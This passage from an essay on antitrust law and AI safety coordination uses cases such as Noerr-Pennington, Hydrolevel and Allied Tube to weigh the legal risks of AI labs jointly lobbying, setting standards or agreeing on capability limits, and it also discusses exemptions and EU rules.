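The protection is known as the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, after two cases. In the first, *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railroads hired a public relations firm to turn Pennsylvania's public and politicians against truckers. The governor vetoed a bill that would have allowed heavier trucks. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not apply to campaigns for or against a law, even if the campaigners want to hurt their competitors. The Court reasoned that government needs to hear from the people its laws affect, and that the Constitution protects the right to petition.

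*United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) extended this protection to lobbying officials in the executive branch. A union and some large coal companies had persuaded the Labor Secretary to raise the minimum wage for companies that sold coal to a federal power authority. Smaller mines could not easily afford the higher wage. The request was lawful even if its purpose was to drive those mines out of business.

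Rival AI labs could jointly publish a report on biological risks and ask Congress to license every frontier model, even if licensing would ruin a smaller competitor. They would run a much greater legal risk if they agreed among themselves not to deal with unlicensed developers. If Congress passes a licensing law, the government is restricting competition and voters can hold it responsible, but nobody outside the industry has approved a restriction that companies impose by agreement.

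The doctrine does not protect a "sham", in which companies use a government process itself to harm a rival, for example by filing baseless objections to delay its permit. It also does not cover a boycott meant to force the government to act. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C. who had together refused new court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees. Labs could ask Congress for a safety law but could not jointly withhold their models until it passed.

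A protected appeal to government can still be used as evidence about other conduct. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The Buist plaintiffs cite that statement as an early sign of coordination. In *Pennington* the Court allowed judges to admit such evidence if it helps to show the purpose of other conduct, so signing the statement was lawful but may still have had consequences.

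Noerr-Pennington makes advising lawmakers the legally safest of a commission's tasks, but it does not ensure that the advice is honest. The railroads' publicity firm had disguised much of its material as the work of independent groups, and the Court found this distasteful but not an antitrust violation. Other laws may still apply to such deception, and in 2009 the appeals court that upheld the ruling against the cigarette makers held that the doctrine did not protect deliberate fraud.

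### The letter that sank Hydrolevel

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) writes a safety code for boilers. By the early 1970s, 46 states had made it law. The code required heating boilers to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water falls too low, since a dry boiler can explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. A small company called Hydrolevel began selling one that cut off the fuel after a short delay, and in 1971 it won over the Brooklyn Union Gas Company, an important McDonnell & Miller customer.

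John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee responsible for that part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and planned a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, who drafted the answer. The answer went out on ASME's letterhead and implied that such devices were dangerous. McDonnell & Miller's salespeople used it to warn customers against Hydrolevel, which eventually went out of business.

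Hydrolevel sued, and in 1982 the Supreme Court held ASME itself liable by six votes to three. ASME was a nonprofit that sold no boiler parts, and it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. But customers had believed the letter because it carried ASME's authority, and the Court reasoned that ASME was best placed to stop its volunteers from misusing that authority.

The Authority planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could easily repeat this mistake. Suppose a startup monitors its models in an unusual way, and someone asks the Authority whether this meets its standard. If an engineer on loan from OpenAI writes the reply, the startup may lose its customers before it knows that anyone asked. The Authority should have its own staff answer such questions, keep competitors' employees out of the decision, and give the startup a chance to respond before publishing the answer. Otherwise,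 a claim for triple damages could bankrupt the Authority, even if its directors knew nothing about the reply.

### How steelmakers outvoted plastic pipe

Unlike the few insiders who misused a committee in *Hydrolevel*, the steel producers in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) won a vote without breaking any rules of the body that held it.

The National Fire Protection Association publishes a model electrical code that many state and local governments adopt with little change. In 1980 a maker of plastic conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, proposed adding its product to the code. A panel of the association approved the proposal, which then needed a simple majority at the annual meeting.

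Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies to pack the meeting. They signed up 230 new members, including employees, sales agents and the wife of a sales director, and paid for them to attend. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the new members how to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

Allied Tube argued that it had in effect been lobbying governments, because they were so likely to adopt the code. The Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two, because nobody had elected or appointed the association to make law and its members included companies with a financial interest in the result. The steelmakers could have taken the same arguments to a state legislature with full immunity. They could also have presented their evidence to the association and tried to persuade its members. But they had no immunity for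 packing the meeting with people who shared their interest to vote out a competitor's product.

Allied Tube lost even though the jury had found that it genuinely believed, at least in part, that plastic conduit was unsafe. Labs that voted to refuse certificates to all open models could be just as sincere about the danger, but they would also be voting against their cheapest competitors.

The damages in the ruling covered only sales lost because buyers and insurers relied on the association's approval. The Court did not decide who would be liable for sales lost because governments had adopted the code. Those who write an AI standard might therefore face smaller claims if it becomes law than if customers follow it voluntarily. But the Authority's certificate would influence customers long before any legislature acted, and if its three founders held all the votes, they could control its decisions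 without packing a meeting.

### Limits on capability

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods improve, and a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

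Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's uncertainty about the next word is, on average, the same as in a random choice among eight equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit would be a minimum. If the labs set it at 5, for example, no lab could train a model that scored 4 until that lab had met the safety condition. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss.

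In law, a common limit on AI capabilities would be an agreement among rivals not to improve their products beyond a certain level. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes the limit, acknowledges that competition drives progress and gives people choice. Its main argument for shared rules is that careful labs would otherwise fall behind. OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models in September at "a real competitive cost". The risk of falling behind is a serious reason for a common limit, but it is uncomfortably close to the engineers' argument that competition pushes everyone into unsafe work, which the Court refused to consider in 1978.

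The proposal does not specify a first limit, who would check compliance or what the penalty would be, so there is not yet an agreement to challenge. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested in November that labs adopt common limits individually, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. This would be legally safer if each lab published its own limit and kept to it whatever its rivals did, because each would be making its own decision. But if each lab adopted the same limit on the understanding that the others would too, a court could infer an agreement, as in *Interstate Circuit*.

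Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but wrote that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It measures only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the reinforcement learning that later teaches it to write code and solve scientific problems.

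That gap would matter in court, because a restriction is harder to defend if it misses the danger it is meant to reduce or if a narrower one would work better. The choice of measure also affects which labs benefit. A floor on perplexity would hold back the lab with the best pretraining, while a lab that relied more on reinforcement learning could keep improving. If the labs chose the measure by vote, a lab put at a disadvantage could cite *Allied Tube*.

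Publishing the figures also carries some risk, because rivals who know one another's progress can more easily match their pace. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki conceding that OpenAI's scores give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Public figures are still safer than private ones, since customers, regulators and smaller developers can also use them. Privately exchanging forecasts for unreleased models would be the most dangerous.

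### From a report to a common speed limit

The courts have hardly begun to deal with agreements on AI safety, so this ranking relies on cases from other industries.

| What the commission or its members do | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report on risks | Low | It leaves every lab free to act as it likes |
| Ask Congress for a law, even one that hurts rivals | Low | Noerr-Pennington protects the request |
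| Share security flaws and attack methods | Low | It helps to fix products, provided nobody discusses prices or release plans |
| Write voluntary test methods in an open process | Fairly low | Courts usually see benefits in common standards |
| Decide which auditors or models get a certificate | Medium | A rejected company can claim that competitors shut it out |
| Exchange private release dates or scores for unreleased models | High | Rivals could use them to match one another's pace |
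| Agree to delay any model that fails a common test | High | It restricts supply, though a narrow test for a grave danger would help the defence |
| Agree to refuse business to developers without a certificate | High | It is a boycott |
| Agree on a general pace of development or a ceiling on capability | Highest | It limits how much the members' products can improve |

Most of a commission's core work, including everything it needs to advise lawmakers, is near the top. The coordinated slowdown that Demis Hassabis mentioned in his July essay is at the bottom, along with anything that would justify Cohere's talk of a "cartel".

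### Exemptions, and the fear of a moat

Congress could exempt safety agreements from the Sherman Act. AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The "moat" would be protection for companies that are already ahead.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), made the same complaint in September. Speaking for himself, he said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Regulation would make it harder for newcomers to enter the market, and the exemption would let existing companies stop competing. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls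 the labs' request "a ruse".

Even if the labs are sincere, it is reasonable to fear that an antitrust exemption would favor the leading ones. An exemption would take away a startup's right to sue, which may be its only real power over a standards body run by its competitors. A company that believes in a slowdown can also profit from one, especially if it is in the lead when everyone agrees to stop.

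Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption too. The Chamber asked them how the law should treat an agreement to slow the release of new AI capabilities, and published their answers anonymously. The most common view was that existing law can handle such agreements but that official guidance would help. One expert said industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that harmed competition. Another warned against letting agencies trade competition for safety at all, because they would soon trade it for other social goals. At least one would accept an exemption for open coordination between labs.

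Several experts preferred a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they have described. In 2000 the department cleared a plan by the Electric Power Research Institute for energy companies to share information about cyberattacks. A similar letter would suit AI labs that want to share information about security flaws. It would be less useful for a slowdown, because it does not bind private plaintiffs such as the four subscribers, and the department can change its mind.

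A 2004 law gives standards bodies some protection. Courts must judge their work by the rule of reason, and a body that notifies the Justice Department and the FTC in advance can be sued only for actual damages, not triple damages. But the law does not protect the companies that take part, and it calls for an open process, a balance of interests and a right of appeal. A body whose three founders held all the votes would probably not qualify. Open membership would also help in an ordinary lawsuit, provided that no single group can use it to pack a meeting and outvote the rest, as the steelmakers did.

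Inviting officials to the meetings gives the labs less antitrust protection than it seems to. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and encouraged their scheme to prop up petrol prices. The Supreme Court said that only approval through the process Congress had set out would have protected them. The labs therefore can't rely on the White House's encouragement to agree on standards as a defence. The Defense Production Act does give antitrust protection to voluntary agreements that the government has sponsored and approved.

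Continuing government supervision gives better protection from antitrust suits. In 1963 the Supreme Court let two Texas securities dealers sue the New York Stock Exchange, which had cut off their telephone links to its members without a hearing. The Court allowed the suit because no agency had the power to review the exchange's decision. In 1975 it protected the exchange's fixed commissions because the SEC supervised them. Hassabis's federally supervised body might get similar protection if Congress wrote the law carefully, but the labs' own Authority would not.

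The labs probably need less new law than their request suggests. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver implies. Those routes are enough for most of the items in the table, but a binding limit on capability is different. The safest way to get one is to ask Congress to impose it on everyone. If that takes too long, a narrow exemption could cover delays for a few named dangers, require an agency to approve each delay, and expire after a year or two.

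### The European rules

EU law also forbids agreements that restrict competition, but Article 101(3) of the EU's main treaty gives companies a defence that American law lacks in this form. They can justify an agreement that promotes technical or economic progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restriction is indispensable and enough competition remains. Labs could try to argue that avoiding a disaster benefits consumers, but an agreement to slow AI development does not obviously promote technical progress. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, common standards are normally lawful if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary and access to the standard is fair.

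The European Commission can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover, though companies in Europe do not face triple damages. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do it. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the agreement. The Commission did not object to the same companies' work on a standard filler neck for the tanks that hold the fluid that cleans the exhaust.
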